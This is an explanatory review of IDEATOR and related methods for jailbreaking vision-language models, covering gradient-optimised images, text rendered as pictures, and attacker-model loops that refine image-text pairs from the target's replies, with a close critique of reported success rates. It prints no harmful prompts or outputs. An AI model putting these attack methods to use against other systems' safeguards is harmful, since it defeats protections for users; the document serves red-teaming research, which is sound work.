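# IDEATOR: using one vision-language model to find image-and-text jailbreaks of others

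## Jailbreaks of vision-language models before IDEATOR

IDEATOR is an automated method for finding failures in the safety training of vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. Ruofan Wang of Fudan University in Shanghai developed it with colleagues at Fudan and elsewhere, and they described it in *IDEATOR* (2024). An attacker VLM writes a text and a description of a picture. A text-to-image diffusion model then draws the picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step until an image matching the description remains. The text and picture go to the target VLM, whose reply guides the next attempt.

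A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content it was trained to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. Developers and outside researchers look for jailbreaks to find weaknesses before others exploit them, a practice known as red teaming. They usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests, or goals, for which the target model gives a harmful answer. This rate depends heavily on who judges the answers and by what standard.

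Attacks also differ in the access they require. A black-box attacker sees only the target's replies, like any customer of a commercial chatbot. A white-box attacker also has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and can use them to compute gradients. A gradient shows how a small change in each part of the input would raise or lower the probability of a chosen output.

By 2024 researchers had two main ways of jailbreaking a VLM through its image input. One computes an image using the model's weights. The other puts the harmful request into a picture by a fixed procedure, often as written words. Wang and colleagues designed IDEATOR to address the limits of both, and took its central idea from work on text-only models.

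### How a VLM processes an image

MiniGPT-4, the main target in the IDEATOR experiments, shows how little is needed to connect an image encoder to a language model. In *MiniGPT-4*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) combined an existing image encoder with an existing language model, Vicuna, and left the weights of both unchanged. The encoder turns a picture into a short series of vectors (lists of numbers). A single added layer, which does little more than a matrix multiplication, converts these vectors into the form in which Vicuna receives words. They take up 32 token positions in Vicuna's input, where a token is a word or part of a word. Vicuna processes them together with the user's text and writes the answer.

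Zhu and colleagues trained only the connecting layer. They first used about five million pairs of images and captions, which took about ten hours on four graphics processors. The resulting model tended to repeat itself and produce sentence fragments, so they added a second stage with about 3,500 cleaned-up image descriptions, which took seven minutes on one processor.

Vicuna had learned from text conversations to refuse harmful requests before it was used in MiniGPT-4. The two later training stages used captions and descriptions to train the connecting layer to match pictures with words. Neither stage trained the model to refuse a harmful picture, or a harmless-looking sentence that a picture makes harmful. MiniGPT-4 therefore has only Vicuna's text-trained refusals to rely on when the dangerous part of a request is in an image. Developers built other open VLMs of the period in a similar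 way, without safety-training the combined model.

*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that images are inherently easier to attack than text, a problem that better safety data would not remove. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker with gradients can adjust all of them at once, each in the useful direction, whereas text is discrete and has to be attacked by replacing one token with another and testing the result. Images also allow far more possible inputs. By the paper's count, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 10^362,507 possible values, while the 32 text tokens that would fill the same space in MiniGPT-4 allow about 10^128 combinations, assuming a dictionary of 10,000 words.

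The encoder would produce nearly the same representation for many of those images, so the comparison overstates the attacker's advantage. The difference in computation is better evidence. Qi and colleagues' attack needed roughly twelve times as much computation when they ran it through text tokens instead of pixels.

### Gradient-based attacks

Qi and colleagues first posted their attack in June 2023 and gave it no name. It now goes by the Visual Adversarial Jailbreak Method (VAJM), a label that Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models*, supplied for convenience. The attack begins with a small collection of 66 derogatory sentences. An optimisation procedure then adjusts an image until the model, given that image, is as likely as possible to produce those sentences. In symbols, it looks for the image x that minimises the sum

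Σ −log p(yᵢ | x),

where each yᵢ is one of the sentences and p(yᵢ | x) is the probability the model assigns to it when x is the input.

Surprisingly, the finished image also made the model comply with harmful requests unrelated to the 66 sentences, so one image could serve many different goals. Qi and colleagues observed this on the open VLMs MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. The weakness was not limited to small research models. Qi and colleagues also report that OpenAI put mitigations in place after confirming similar threats in its own tests, and cited their work in its safety documentation for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 with image input.

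Ruofan Wang developed an earlier attack in response to a defect in VAJM. Wang is the first author of both the 2024 paper that named VAJM and the IDEATOR paper, and Xingjun Ma and Yu-Gang Jiang co-authored both. Wang and colleagues noticed that VAJM images made a model's output more toxic but less responsive, so the model would write a hostile passage without carrying out the request. Attacks that instead push a model to begin its answer with agreement had the opposite problem, because the model would agree and then write something harmless.

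Their Universal Master Key (UMK) attack optimises for both aims in two stages. It first optimises an image, starting from random noise, to produce harmful output, much as VAJM does. It then optimises that image jointly with a string of text tokens appended to the user's request, to make an agreeing answer more probable. The two objectives compensate for each other's defects, and an attacker can use the final image and text with any request.

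These methods all require the target's weights. Anyone can download the weights of MiniGPT-4 or LLaVA, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep those of GPT-4o and Claude private. In the UMK paper, Wang and colleagues defended white-box access as a reasonable assumption, arguing that open models already contained enough knowledge to supply dangerous instructions. In the IDEATOR paper, they call such access "less practical in real-world scenarios". These positions are compatible because the UMK paper was concerned with the misuse of open models, while IDEATOR is meant for testing any model. The change of emphasis explains why the researchers moved to a black-box method.

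An attacker might avoid the restriction by computing an image on an open model and using it unchanged against a closed one. The evidence that this works is mixed. Qi and colleagues found that their images transferred among their three open targets, though two of them, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, contain the same language model. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) looked for images that would transfer between VLMs more generally and did not find them. Success on one open model is therefore a poor guide to whether a gradient-based image will work on others.

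Wang and colleagues also object that images of this kind are so distorted or meaningless that a safety filter can easily catch them. This objection fits UMK, whose image is developed from random noise. It fits VAJM less well, because Qi and colleagues also tested a version that starts from an ordinary picture of a panda and changes each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 255. The dependence on model weights is the more serious of the two limitations.

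### Structure-based attacks

FigStep, which Yichen Gong and colleagues introduced in 2023, requires only the ability to send the model a picture. It renders the harmful text as an image, so the request reaches the model through the image encoder rather than as typed text. This exploits a gap left by text-only safety training, since the same request may get past a model's refusals if they depend on recognising harmful requests in typed text.

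Xin Liu and colleagues found that a picture relevant to a harmful question can compromise a VLM, and they built MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark of such pictures, to measure how well models resist them. Some of the pictures combine a scene related to the question with written words. Later researchers, including Wang's group, also use the benchmark's way of making pictures as an attack to compare with their own methods.

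Both methods are black-box and produce images that people can understand. Their weakness is that people design the layout once, and every later attack repeats it with different contents. A model could pass such a test by learning to resist pictures of text while remaining vulnerable to other uses of an image. Wang and colleagues also criticize these methods as inflexible and hard to scale, and link this to a shortage of data. Few collections paired harmful requests with images, so researchers kept converting the plentiful text-only collections into pictures.

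Fixed recipes also fail on some subjects. In *Arondight*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) ran FigStep against GPT-4 and the open model Qwen-VL and recorded no successes on requests about child abuse or adult content. (The first author is Yi Liu of City University of Hong Kong, and the group is separate from the one behind MM-SafetyBench.) If the target refuses, a fixed recipe has no step for working out why or trying something else.

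### Using one model to attack another

Researchers had already automated the search for jailbreaks of text-only models. In 2023, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, by Patrick Chao and colleagues, introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). PAIR gives a harmful goal to an attacker language model, which writes a prompt for the target model. A judge model scores how far the target's answer fulfils the goal. The attacker then receives the answer and the score and revises the prompt. The cycle repeats until the judge finds a success or PAIR reaches its limit on attempts.

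PAIR needs no gradients because it uses only the target's replies, and it needs no training because the attacker is an existing language model following instructions. It writes prompts in ordinary, readable language and can change its approach from one attempt to the next. Neither family of image attack had all these properties. Gradient-based methods adapt to the target but need its weights, which structure-based methods don't require, though they also don't adapt.

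IDEATOR applies this idea to VLMs. The attacker has to interpret pictures as well as text, because it reviews the image from the previous attempt along with the target's reply. It also has to produce pictures, which most VLMs cannot do, so Wang and colleagues have the attacker describe the picture in words and use the diffusion model to generate it.

The IDEATOR paper describes IDEATOR as, to its authors' knowledge, "the first red-team VLM against other VLMs". Arondight casts some doubt on this claim. Liu and colleagues posted the Arondight paper in July 2024 and published it at ACM Multimedia 2024, where UMK also appeared. They present Arondight as the first red-teaming framework for VLMs, and one of its components is called the "red team VLM".

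That component is GPT-4, working with OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2. From prompts that follow a fixed template, it produces ten harmful images for each of 14 categories of prohibited content. A separate language model writes the texts, and Liu and colleagues do train this one, using reinforcement learning, a procedure that adjusts a model to increase a numerical reward. An automatic toxicity detector scores the harmfulness of the target's reply, and the reward rises with that score. Further terms in the reward favour texts that are varied, differ from earlier ones and relate to the image. Without the variety terms, a model trained this way tends to settle on a few prompts that work and repeat them. Arondight then combines images and texts at random and sends the pairs to the target.

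Wang and colleagues call Arondight concurrent and independent work, and describe it as training a red-team language model to write queries linked to malicious images. This description is accurate but omits the VLM that makes those images. Whether IDEATOR was the first to use a red-team VLM depends on what such a model has to do. Arondight had one if making attack images is enough, but not if the VLM has to conduct the attack by examining each reply and composing the next attempt. Arondight's VLM finishes its work before the target receives anything, and the feedback goes to the language model that writes the texts.

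The narrower claim is still substantial, because in IDEATOR a single model writes both the text and the image description for each attempt and can decide how to divide a request between them. The image may contain the harmful element while the text stays bland, or it may only support a fictional scene that the text sets up. Arondight's reward favours text close to the subject of the image, which rules out some of these combinations, and its random pairing prevents any plan that depends on a particular image. IDEATOR also needs no collection of harmful examples to train on, but PAIR already had that advantage. IDEATOR is best understood as PAIR's cycle with an image added.

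### Versions of the paper

The IDEATOR paper changed considerably between its first posting and its publication. The original 2024 preprint had four authors and the subtitle *Jailbreaking VLMs Using VLMs*. A revision with five authors, subtitled *Jailbreaking Large Vision-Language Models Using Themselves*, included Meta's Chameleon among the targets for transferred attacks. The final version (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), published at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) in October 2025, had nine authors and added "and Benchmarking" to the subtitle. This refers to VLJailbreakBench, a set of test inputs that the researchers generated with IDEATOR and ran on 11 newer VLMs. The published paper kept the central experiment, an attack on MiniGPT-4, a small research model from 2023, and also includes tests of commercial systems as they stood in February 2025.

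## How IDEATOR searches for a jailbreak

IDEATOR's attacker model sends the target queries that each pair one image with one text. The attacker works from a record of the exchange so far, while the target receives each query without the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues assume black-box access to the target. The attacker tries to bypass the target's safeguards, whether its developers trained them in or wrote them into the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a user's input.

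The target has no record of earlier queries, so it cannot detect that it has just refused a similar request, though a commercial service that monitors its users might. This also limits the attacker, which cannot lead the target towards the goal over several turns and must make every query work alone. A successful picture and text therefore form a complete attack, which researchers can save and send unchanged to another model. PAIR also queries its target without a record of earlier attempts.

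### One round of the attack

The attacker model's output always has the same three fields: an analysis of the target's last reply, a text prompt and a description of an image. Wang and colleagues write M_A for the attacker model, M_V for the target (their "victim") and G for the goal. In the first round there is no reply to analyse and no earlier picture, so the attacker works from the goal alone:

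O⁽¹⁾ = M_A(∅, G) = {∅, P_t⁽¹⁾, P_i⁽¹⁾}

The first ∅ stands for the missing image and the second for the missing analysis. P_t is the text prompt and P_i the image description, from which the diffusion model draws the image I₁. The target then replies:

R₁ = M_V(I₁, P_t⁽¹⁾)

In every later round n, the attacker receives the previous image and the previous reply, and adds an analysis Aₙ:

O⁽ⁿ⁾ = M_A(Iₙ₋₁, Rₙ₋₁) = {Aₙ, P_t⁽ⁿ⁾, P_i⁽ⁿ⁾}

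This formula lists only what is new in round n. It no longer includes the goal, though IDEATOR still restates the goal with each reply it passes back. It also omits the earlier rounds, which remain in the attacker's conversation history.

Suppose the target refuses G in the first round with response R₁. The attacker model receives I₁ and R₁. In its analysis A₂, it might attribute the refusal to the wording of the text, then write blander text and describe an image that conveys more of the meaning. The diffusion model generates I₂ from the new description, and the target receives I₂ and P_t⁽²⁾ with no record of the first round. If R₂ gives a harmful answer to G, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, the attacker receives I₂ and R₂ for a third round.

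Unlike PAIR, the published IDEATOR algorithm has no judge model and does not stop at the first success. It runs for all its rounds and stores every image-text pair it produces. Instead of receiving a score, the attacker writes its own analysis before the next attempt. This is a form of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model produces intermediate steps before its answer. The benefit may be modest, since Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) found that removing a similar self-assessment from PAIR's attacker lowered its success rate against Vicuna from 93% to 87%.

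The diffusion model can also leave out a detail that the attack depends on. The attacker can notice this only because it receives the image as well as the reply. In *JPRO*, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2025) built a similar loop around Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the image generator that IDEATOR uses, and added a component that checks and repairs each picture. Without that component, their attack needed more rounds and succeeded less often. In *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026) used a different image generator and looked through their failed attacks by hand. The target had refused in the large majority of them, and faulty pictures explained few of the failures. Their inspection was informal, but it suggests that the target's safeguards are now the main obstacle.

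### The choice of attacker model

In the main experiments, the version of MiniGPT-4 built on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna is both the attacker and the first target. Wang and colleagues chose an open model so that others could reproduce the work, and preferred this version to the 7-billion-parameter one because it was more capable. They also chose it because Vicuna has weak safety training and writes attacks more readily than LLaMA, which often refuses.

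In the 2024 preprint, Wang and colleagues tried customised versions of GPT-4o as the attacker. GPT-4o is far more capable than MiniGPT-4, but it tended to avoid writing malicious content, probably because of its built-in safeguards. They list this among the method's limitations. Models permissive enough to act as the attacker tend to be less capable than those that refuse.

The PAIR experiments had already shown that a larger model is not always a better attacker. Chao and colleagues attacked Vicuna with three models and succeeded 88% of the time with the open model Mixtral, 78% with Vicuna itself and 69% with GPT-3.5, which they listed as the largest of the three. They suspected that GPT-3.5's safety training made it a weaker attacker, and they also found it harder to get correctly formatted output from it.

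By 2025 the trade-off had become less severe. Zhou and colleagues tried three attackers in their own loop against the open model InternVL2.5. GPT-4.1 had a success rate of 74.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.5%, and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B 58.5%. Gemini refused to act as the attacker more often, and Qwen was weaker at handling images and text together, but all three were usable. Wang and colleagues also moved to a stronger commercial attacker when they built their benchmark.

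The loop does not require MiniGPT-4. Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026), in *PHANTOM*, used IDEATOR to generate attacks on six newer open VLMs. Cui and colleagues reran IDEATOR with Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, an open model released years after Vicuna, and obtained harmful answers from GPT-4o for about 62% of the goals in MM-SafetyBench within three rounds. Each success rate for IDEATOR therefore applies to a particular pair of attacker and target.

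### Breadth and depth

IDEATOR can continue an attempt or abandon it and start another. Depth is the number of rounds in each attempt, and breadth is the number of separate attempts per goal. Wang and colleagues set depth to 3 and breadth to 7, which allows at most 21 queries per goal.

The IDEATOR paper describes breadth as a way to launch diverse attacks. But in its algorithm, each new attempt starts from the goal alone, without information about what the other attempts have tried, so any variety must come from randomness in the attacker model's choice of words.

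The IDEATOR paper tests what each setting contributes by varying both on 100 goals from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, with MiniGPT-4 as the target. The table gives the success rates, with the maximum number of queries per goal in brackets.

| | Breadth 1 | Breadth 3 | Breadth 5 | Breadth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 | 45% (1) | 64% (3) | 78% (5) | 85% (7) |
| Depth 2 | 55% (2) | 76% (6) | 87% (10) | 92% (14) |
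| Depth 3 | 68% (3) | 80% (9) | 90% (15) | 94% (21) |

The success rate rises along every row and down every column of the table. Part of that rise would occur without refinement, because each added round gives the attack another chance to succeed. A fair test of refinement therefore compares settings that use similar numbers of queries.

With three queries, refining one attempt over three rounds works slightly better than making three single-round attempts, succeeding on 68% of goals rather than 64%. With larger budgets, making more attempts with fewer rounds each works better. Seven single-round attempts succeed on 85% of goals, while three attempts of three rounds (nine queries) succeed on 80%. Seven attempts of two rounds (14 queries) succeed on 92%, compared with 90% for five attempts of three rounds (15 queries).

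These gaps are small. Each percentage point is one goal, and the standard error of the difference between two rates is about five points if the runs are independent. The table doesn't show that fresh starts are better, but it also gives little evidence that seeing the target's replies helps the attacker much more than just having another try. The most direct test would compare 21 single-round attempts with seven three-round attempts, but the table only goes up to a breadth of seven.

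Chao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about PAIR. Most of its successes came in the first or second query of an attempt, and they settled on 30 attempts of three rounds each. Performance fell in attempts of more than 50 rounds because the attacker got stuck repeating itself.

Refinement may matter more against a better-defended target. On GPT-4o, Zhou and colleagues found that refining one plan over seven rounds succeeded on 22.5% of goals, while trying seven plans for one round each succeeded on 14.75%. Their test set had 2,000 goals, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Their loop also gives the attacker scores and advice from a separate model, which may make its later rounds more useful than IDEATOR's. MiniGPT-4, by contrast, gives a harmful answer to nearly half the goals on the first query, so a new guess is often good enough against it.

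The same grid casts some doubt on the abstract's figure of 5.34 queries on average for the attacks that reach a 94% success rate. Wang and colleagues describe this as the average for a successful attack. If all the cells come from the same runs, 45 goals succeeded at the first query. Even if the other 49 succeeded as late as the table allows, the average over all 94 successes would be only about 4.7. An average of 5.34 is possible if the six failures are included at 21 queries each. Either the average includes the failures or the cells come from separate runs.

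### The argument that IDEATOR includes other attacks

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for IDEATOR's success. They consider the set of attacks that it generates at a given breadth and depth, and let both grow without limit. The result, A_IDEATOR, is the set of all attacks the method could ever produce. Some of IDEATOR's pictures combine a scene related to the goal with written words, much like those of MM-SafetyBench. From this they infer that A_IDEATOR contains attacks equivalent to MM-SafetyBench's, and conclude that

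ASR_IDEATOR ≥ ASR_MM-SafetyBench

The paper extends the argument to role-play, emotional manipulation and other types of attack. If A_IDEATOR contains them all, its success rate must be at least as high as that of the best one among them.

The evidence for the first step is a handful of similar-looking pictures. Inclusion requires that IDEATOR be able to produce a successful attack for every goal on which MM-SafetyBench succeeds. The similarity is weak evidence of this, because a small change in wording or layout can make a model refuse a request it would otherwise answer.

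The inclusion arguably holds for nearly any attacker model, even a poor one, because a model that picks its words at random will eventually produce almost any text. But it can't be used to predict how long the search takes. If a particular attack has a one in a thousand chance of appearing in each query, 21 independent queries will find it only about 2% of the time. The inequality holds for an unlimited search, but all measured success rates come from searches with a limited number of queries.

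In Wang and colleagues' tests, MM-SafetyBench, which follows a fixed recipe and makes one attempt per goal, succeeded on 66% of the same 100 goals. IDEATOR succeeded on 45% with one query and 64% with three fresh attempts. It overtakes MM-SafetyBench only when it has enough attempts, so the range of attacks it could produce does not by itself give it an advantage.

The instructions given to the attacker also affect what a limited search finds. Cui and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, object that IDEATOR's fixed template limits the attacks it can reach and that its search reuses nothing learned from earlier goals. One of their experiments isolates the effect of instructions. With a generic set, their attacker model succeeded against GPT-4o on 35.4% of goals. After an automated procedure revised the instructions based on past failures, the same model with unchanged weights succeeded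 on 68.7%. The model could in principle have written the same attacks with either set, but the revised instructions made effective ones more likely to appear.

Wang and colleagues say the breadth-depth table confirms that a larger search approaches the theoretical limit by discovering more diverse strategies, but the table measures only how many goals succeed and cannot show how varied the successful attacks were. More tries would raise the success rate even if the strategies were all alike, as long as the outcome of each try was partly random.

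### Separate attempts and hard goals

The last step of the argument turns the inequality into an estimate. If the types of attack contribute independently, Wang and colleagues write, the overall success rate is approximately

ASR_IDEATOR = 1 − Π(1 − ASRᵢ)

where ASRᵢ is the success rate of type i and Π means that the terms are multiplied together. In words, a goal survives only if every type of attack fails on it, and the probability of that is the product of the separate failure rates.

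They give no separate success rates for the types, but the same reasoning applies to repeated attempts, and the table has figures for those. A single query fails on 55% of goals. If failures were independent across the whole set, seven fresh attempts would all fail on 0.55⁷, or 1.5%, of goals, for a success rate of 98.5%. The measured rate is 85%, which leaves fifteen goals unsolved instead of the one or two expected under independence. An attempt of three rounds succeeds 68% of the time, so the expected rate after seven such attempts is more than 99.9%, but the measured rate is 94%.

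The formula fails because goals differ in difficulty. Failure on the first attempt is a sign that a goal is one of the harder ones, so a second attempt on it is less likely to succeed than the overall rate of 45% suggests. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a paper on repeated sampling from language models, gives the calculation for this case. If problem i has its own chance pᵢ of success on each attempt, the average success rate after k attempts is

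1 − E[(1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

where E is the average over problems. This can never exceed the figure obtained by putting the average chance into the simple formula, and it falls below that figure for two or more attempts whenever the chances differ. Attempts on any one goal can therefore be fully independent while the total still falls short.

The depth-1 row of the table is close to what we would expect if every attempt succeeded on 31 of the 100 goals and each attempt had a 20% chance of success on each of the other 69. The expected success rates after one, three, five and seven attempts would then be 45%, 65%, 77% and 86%, and the measured rates are 45%, 64%, 78% and 85%. An easy group of about that size is plausible, since MiniGPT-4 gave harmful answers to 35 of the goals when Wang and colleagues asked without using an attack. However, other mixtures of easy and hard goals would fit these four measurements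 equally well.

The choice of mixture matters for larger budgets. If every remaining goal had a 20% chance, 21 fresh attempts would solve more than 99% of the set, but IDEATOR solved 94% with as many queries. A few goals with much smaller chances would hardly affect the first seven attempts but would make up most of the later failures. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports this pattern in repeated attempts to jailbreak leading AI systems with 159 harmful prompts. The chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially for each prompt, as the independence formula predicts, but the average across prompts usually fell much more slowly because some prompts had only a minute chance of success on any one attempt.

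## What the reported success rates measure

IDEATOR's main result is a 94% success rate against MiniGPT-4. Wang and colleagues drew 100 goals at random from AdvBench's 520 harmful requests, most of which ask for dangerous or illegal advice, leaving out goals that white-box attacks had used for optimisation. They read MiniGPT-4's replies and counted an attack as successful if a reply contained harmful content that was relevant to the goal and actionable.

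Reading the replies matters because MiniGPT-4 may agree to a request and then write something harmless. An automatic check that looks only for refusal phrases would count such a reply as a success. Wang and colleagues judged replies by hand in the UMK paper because keyword checks tend to inflate success rates. But hand judging has no agreed standard, as Qi and colleagues acknowledged when discussing their own tests, and the IDEATOR paper does not report how many people judged the replies or how often they agreed. *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (2025), a survey of attacks on VLMs, found that researchers use inconsistent metrics and interpret ASR differently from task to task. For jailbreaks, it recommends measuring how harmful the content is.

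### Comparison with other attacks

Wang and colleagues compared IDEATOR with five other attacks. One of them, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), is a white-box attack originally developed for text-only models. It adds a string of tokens to the request and uses gradients to find replacement tokens that make an agreeing answer more likely. GCG-V has the same objective but changes an image instead. The table also gives the rates from the UMK paper, where an overlapping group of researchers ran four of these attacks on MiniGPT-4, also with 100 AdvBench goals.

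| Attack | Access | ASR in the IDEATOR paper | ASR in the UMK paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 35% | 37% |
| GCG | White-box | 50% | 50% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Black-box | 66% | – |
| VAJM | White-box | 68% | 64% |
| GCG-V | White-box | 85% | 83% |
| UMK | White-box | 94% | 96% |
| IDEATOR | Black-box | 94% | – |

MiniGPT-4 gave harmful answers to 35 of the 100 goals without any attack, so IDEATOR's 94% success rate overstates what the attack contributed. A better measure is its success on the other 65 goals. IDEATOR must have obtained harmful answers to at least 59 of them, which is still a high rate.

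A sample of 100 goals also leaves some uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for 94 successes runs from about 87% to 97%, which doesn't account for inconsistent judging. IDEATOR's 28-point lead over MM-SafetyBench is far too large to be chance. Its nine-point lead over GCG-V is borderline, at about twice the standard error if we treat the two results as independent. Success rates for the same attack differ by up to four points between the two papers, so a gap of that size between two attacks is weak evidence that one is better.

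The number of tries is a bigger problem for the comparison. IDEATOR sends up to 21 queries per goal and succeeds if any one of them gets a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues do not state how many replies they sampled for the other attacks. If they sampled one, the table compares the best of 21 tries with a single try. IDEATOR's first query succeeds on only 45% of goals, a lower rate than any of the other attacks achieved.

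More replies also give the judges more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepted 1% of harmless replies, a goal that received 21 harmless replies would have about a 19% chance of counting as a success.

The white-box attacks, however, do most of their computation before they send any test queries. UMK takes 7,000 optimisation steps, using 66 AdvBench goals as examples in the last 2,000, so counting only queries would understate the computation it needs. But it runs this optimisation only once, while IDEATOR starts a new search for every goal. For a tester without access to the weights, MM-SafetyBench is the more relevant comparison, and a fair test would give it as many tries as IDEATOR.

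### Results by type of harm

Wang and colleagues also tested IDEATOR on the 40 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues wrote to evaluate VAJM. The four categories are attacks on people's identity, disinformation, violence or crime, and hostility towards humanity, which Qi and colleagues label X-risk. The table gives the success rates from the IDEATOR paper's supplement.

| Category | No attack | GCG | MM-SafetyBench | GCG-V | VAJM | UMK | IDEATOR |
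|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attack | 30.8% | 49.2% | 56.9% | 66.2% | 81.5% | 87.7% | 100.0% |
| Disinformation | 53.3% | 48.9% | 57.8% | 64.4% | 82.2% | 95.6% | 88.9% |
| Violence or crime | 57.3% | 57.3% | 62.7% | 84.0% | 85.3% | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| X-risk | 33.3% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 6.7% | 60.0% | 46.7% | 66.7% |

IDEATOR has the highest rate in two categories and UMK in the other two. However, the X-risk category appears to contain only three instructions. Qi and colleagues' paper gives a total of 40 instructions but no count for each category. They sampled ten replies per instruction, so three instructions would give 30 replies, and all their X-risk rates are multiples of one thirtieth. The rates in the other categories fit 13, 9 and 15 instructions, apart from one figure that is off by a tenth of a percentage point, and the four counts add up to 40.

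On that count, IDEATOR's 66.7% for X-risk means that it succeeded on two thirds of the instructions. Its lead over VAJM's 60% is meaningless. Qi and colleagues themselves measured 73.3% for one version of VAJM on the same instructions and target.

The table also probably mixes two ways of scoring. The rates for no attack, GCG, GCG-V, VAJM and UMK are identical to those in the UMK paper, where each rate is an average over five replies per instruction. MM-SafetyBench's rates fit the same method. IDEATOR's four rates, however, correspond to whole numbers of instructions (13 of 13, 8 of 9, 14 of 15 and 2 of 3), and averages over several replies would rarely all do so. Wang and colleagues probably counted an instruction as solved if any of IDEATOR's attempts succeeded.

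This difference favours IDEATOR, and we can estimate its effect on the comparison with UMK. UMK's rates correspond to 57 harmful replies out of 65 for identity attacks, 43 out of 45 for disinformation, 74 out of 75 for violence or crime, and 7 out of 15 for X-risk. Each instruction was tried five times, so these replies must come from at least 12, 9, 15 and 2 instructions respectively. UMK therefore got a harmful reply to at least 38 of the 40 instructions, compared with 37 for IDEATOR. When both are scored this way, UMK is at least as good as IDEATOR on this set.

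IDEATOR writes a new attack for each goal, an advantage that the averages don't capture. GCG-V and UMK depend more on the examples used to optimise them. In the UMK paper, Wang and colleagues attribute UMK's weak result on X-risk to the wording of the instructions, which are mostly questions, whereas the examples were commands. An attacker model can adapt to either form, though three instructions are too few to test this.

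### What the image adds

Wang and colleagues tested IDEATOR's texts and images separately to find out whether the attack needs both. The texts alone succeeded on 86% of goals and the images alone on 85%, compared with 94% for the pairs. Adding images to the texts achieved eight more goals out of 100, a little less than twice the standard error of the difference.

The texts and the images failed on different subjects. MiniGPT-4 was more likely to refuse the texts on crime, probably because its language model had learned to refuse such written requests. The images were less effective at producing hate speech or content about self-harm. This difference may explain much of the benefit of using both. A tester who tried the texts and the images separately, and counted a success with either, would also achieve more goals than with one alone. Wang and colleagues do not report the success rate for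 that approach, so it isn't clear how much the pairing itself adds.

The text-only result may also understate what a purely textual attack could do, because the attacker model wrote these texts to accompany images and some would make less sense alone. PAIR reached an 88% success rate against Vicuna, MiniGPT-4's language model, so images are not necessary for a high success rate against this target.

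The pairs needed 5.34 queries on average, compared with 5.84 for images alone and 7.46 for texts alone. If these averages count each failure as 21 queries, as the breadth-depth results suggest, the eight additional failures with texts alone would account for 1.68 of the 2.12-query difference from the pairs.

A newer benchmark, *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tests the effects of text and images more systematically. (The first author is Tianshi Wang of Tongji University, and the group is separate from IDEATOR's.) The benchmark combines 272 harmful requests with six ways of framing the text, five kinds of relevant picture and two ways of delivering the instruction, as typed text or as words in an image, for a total of 16,320 inputs. The group ran these on 16 VLMs. GPT-5 scored each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a success.

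The framing of the text made the largest difference, with more than 40 percentage points between the most and least effective framings. In a separate comparison, inputs without a picture succeeded 34.8% of the time, and adding a relevant picture raised this by 8 to 13 points, depending on the kind of picture. Blank images, random noise and nature scenes added at most 2.2 points, so the increase comes mainly from the picture's meaning. Instructions shown as words in an image succeeded 40.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for typed instructions. Most of that gap remained after the researchers excluded replies in which the model had misunderstood the input.

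The MMJailBench experiments did not include IDEATOR, and their fixed framings and pictures did not adapt to the target's replies. Even so, the gain from a relevant picture is close to the eight points that IDEATOR gained by adding images to its texts. Both results suggest that the text accounts for most of an attack's success and that a suitable image adds a little more. IDEATOR's image-only result of 85% fits this pattern less well. It may reflect the weaknesses of MiniGPT-4, which had no safety training with images, and Wang and colleagues do not describe what text, if any, accompanied those images.

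### Transfer to other models

To test whether the attacks work on other VLMs, Wang and colleagues sent the image-text pairs that IDEATOR generated against MiniGPT-4, unchanged, to three other models. InstructBLIP, like MiniGPT-4, uses a version of Vicuna. The version of LLaVA tested uses LLaMA-2-Chat, which has stronger safety training. Meta's Chameleon processes images and text together in a single model from the start, instead of receiving the output of a separate image encoder.

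| | LLaVA | InstructBLIP | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 46% | 29% | 22% |
| IDEATOR, transferred from MiniGPT-4 | 82% | 88% | 75% |

These results are more impressive in one respect than the 94% on MiniGPT-4, because the three targets rarely gave harmful answers without an attack. IDEATOR raised the success rate by 75 percentage points on LLaVA, 76 on InstructBLIP and 59 on Chameleon. The high rate on LLaVA also shows that the attacks do not depend on a weakness specific to Vicuna.

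The transfer success rates are hard to judge because Wang and colleagues do not state how many pairs they sent for each goal. If they sent all 21 pairs from each search and counted any success, the attack had 21 chances to succeed against each new target. If they sent one pair per goal, the attacks transferred very well. MM-SafetyBench's rates may be based on a single picture for each goal.

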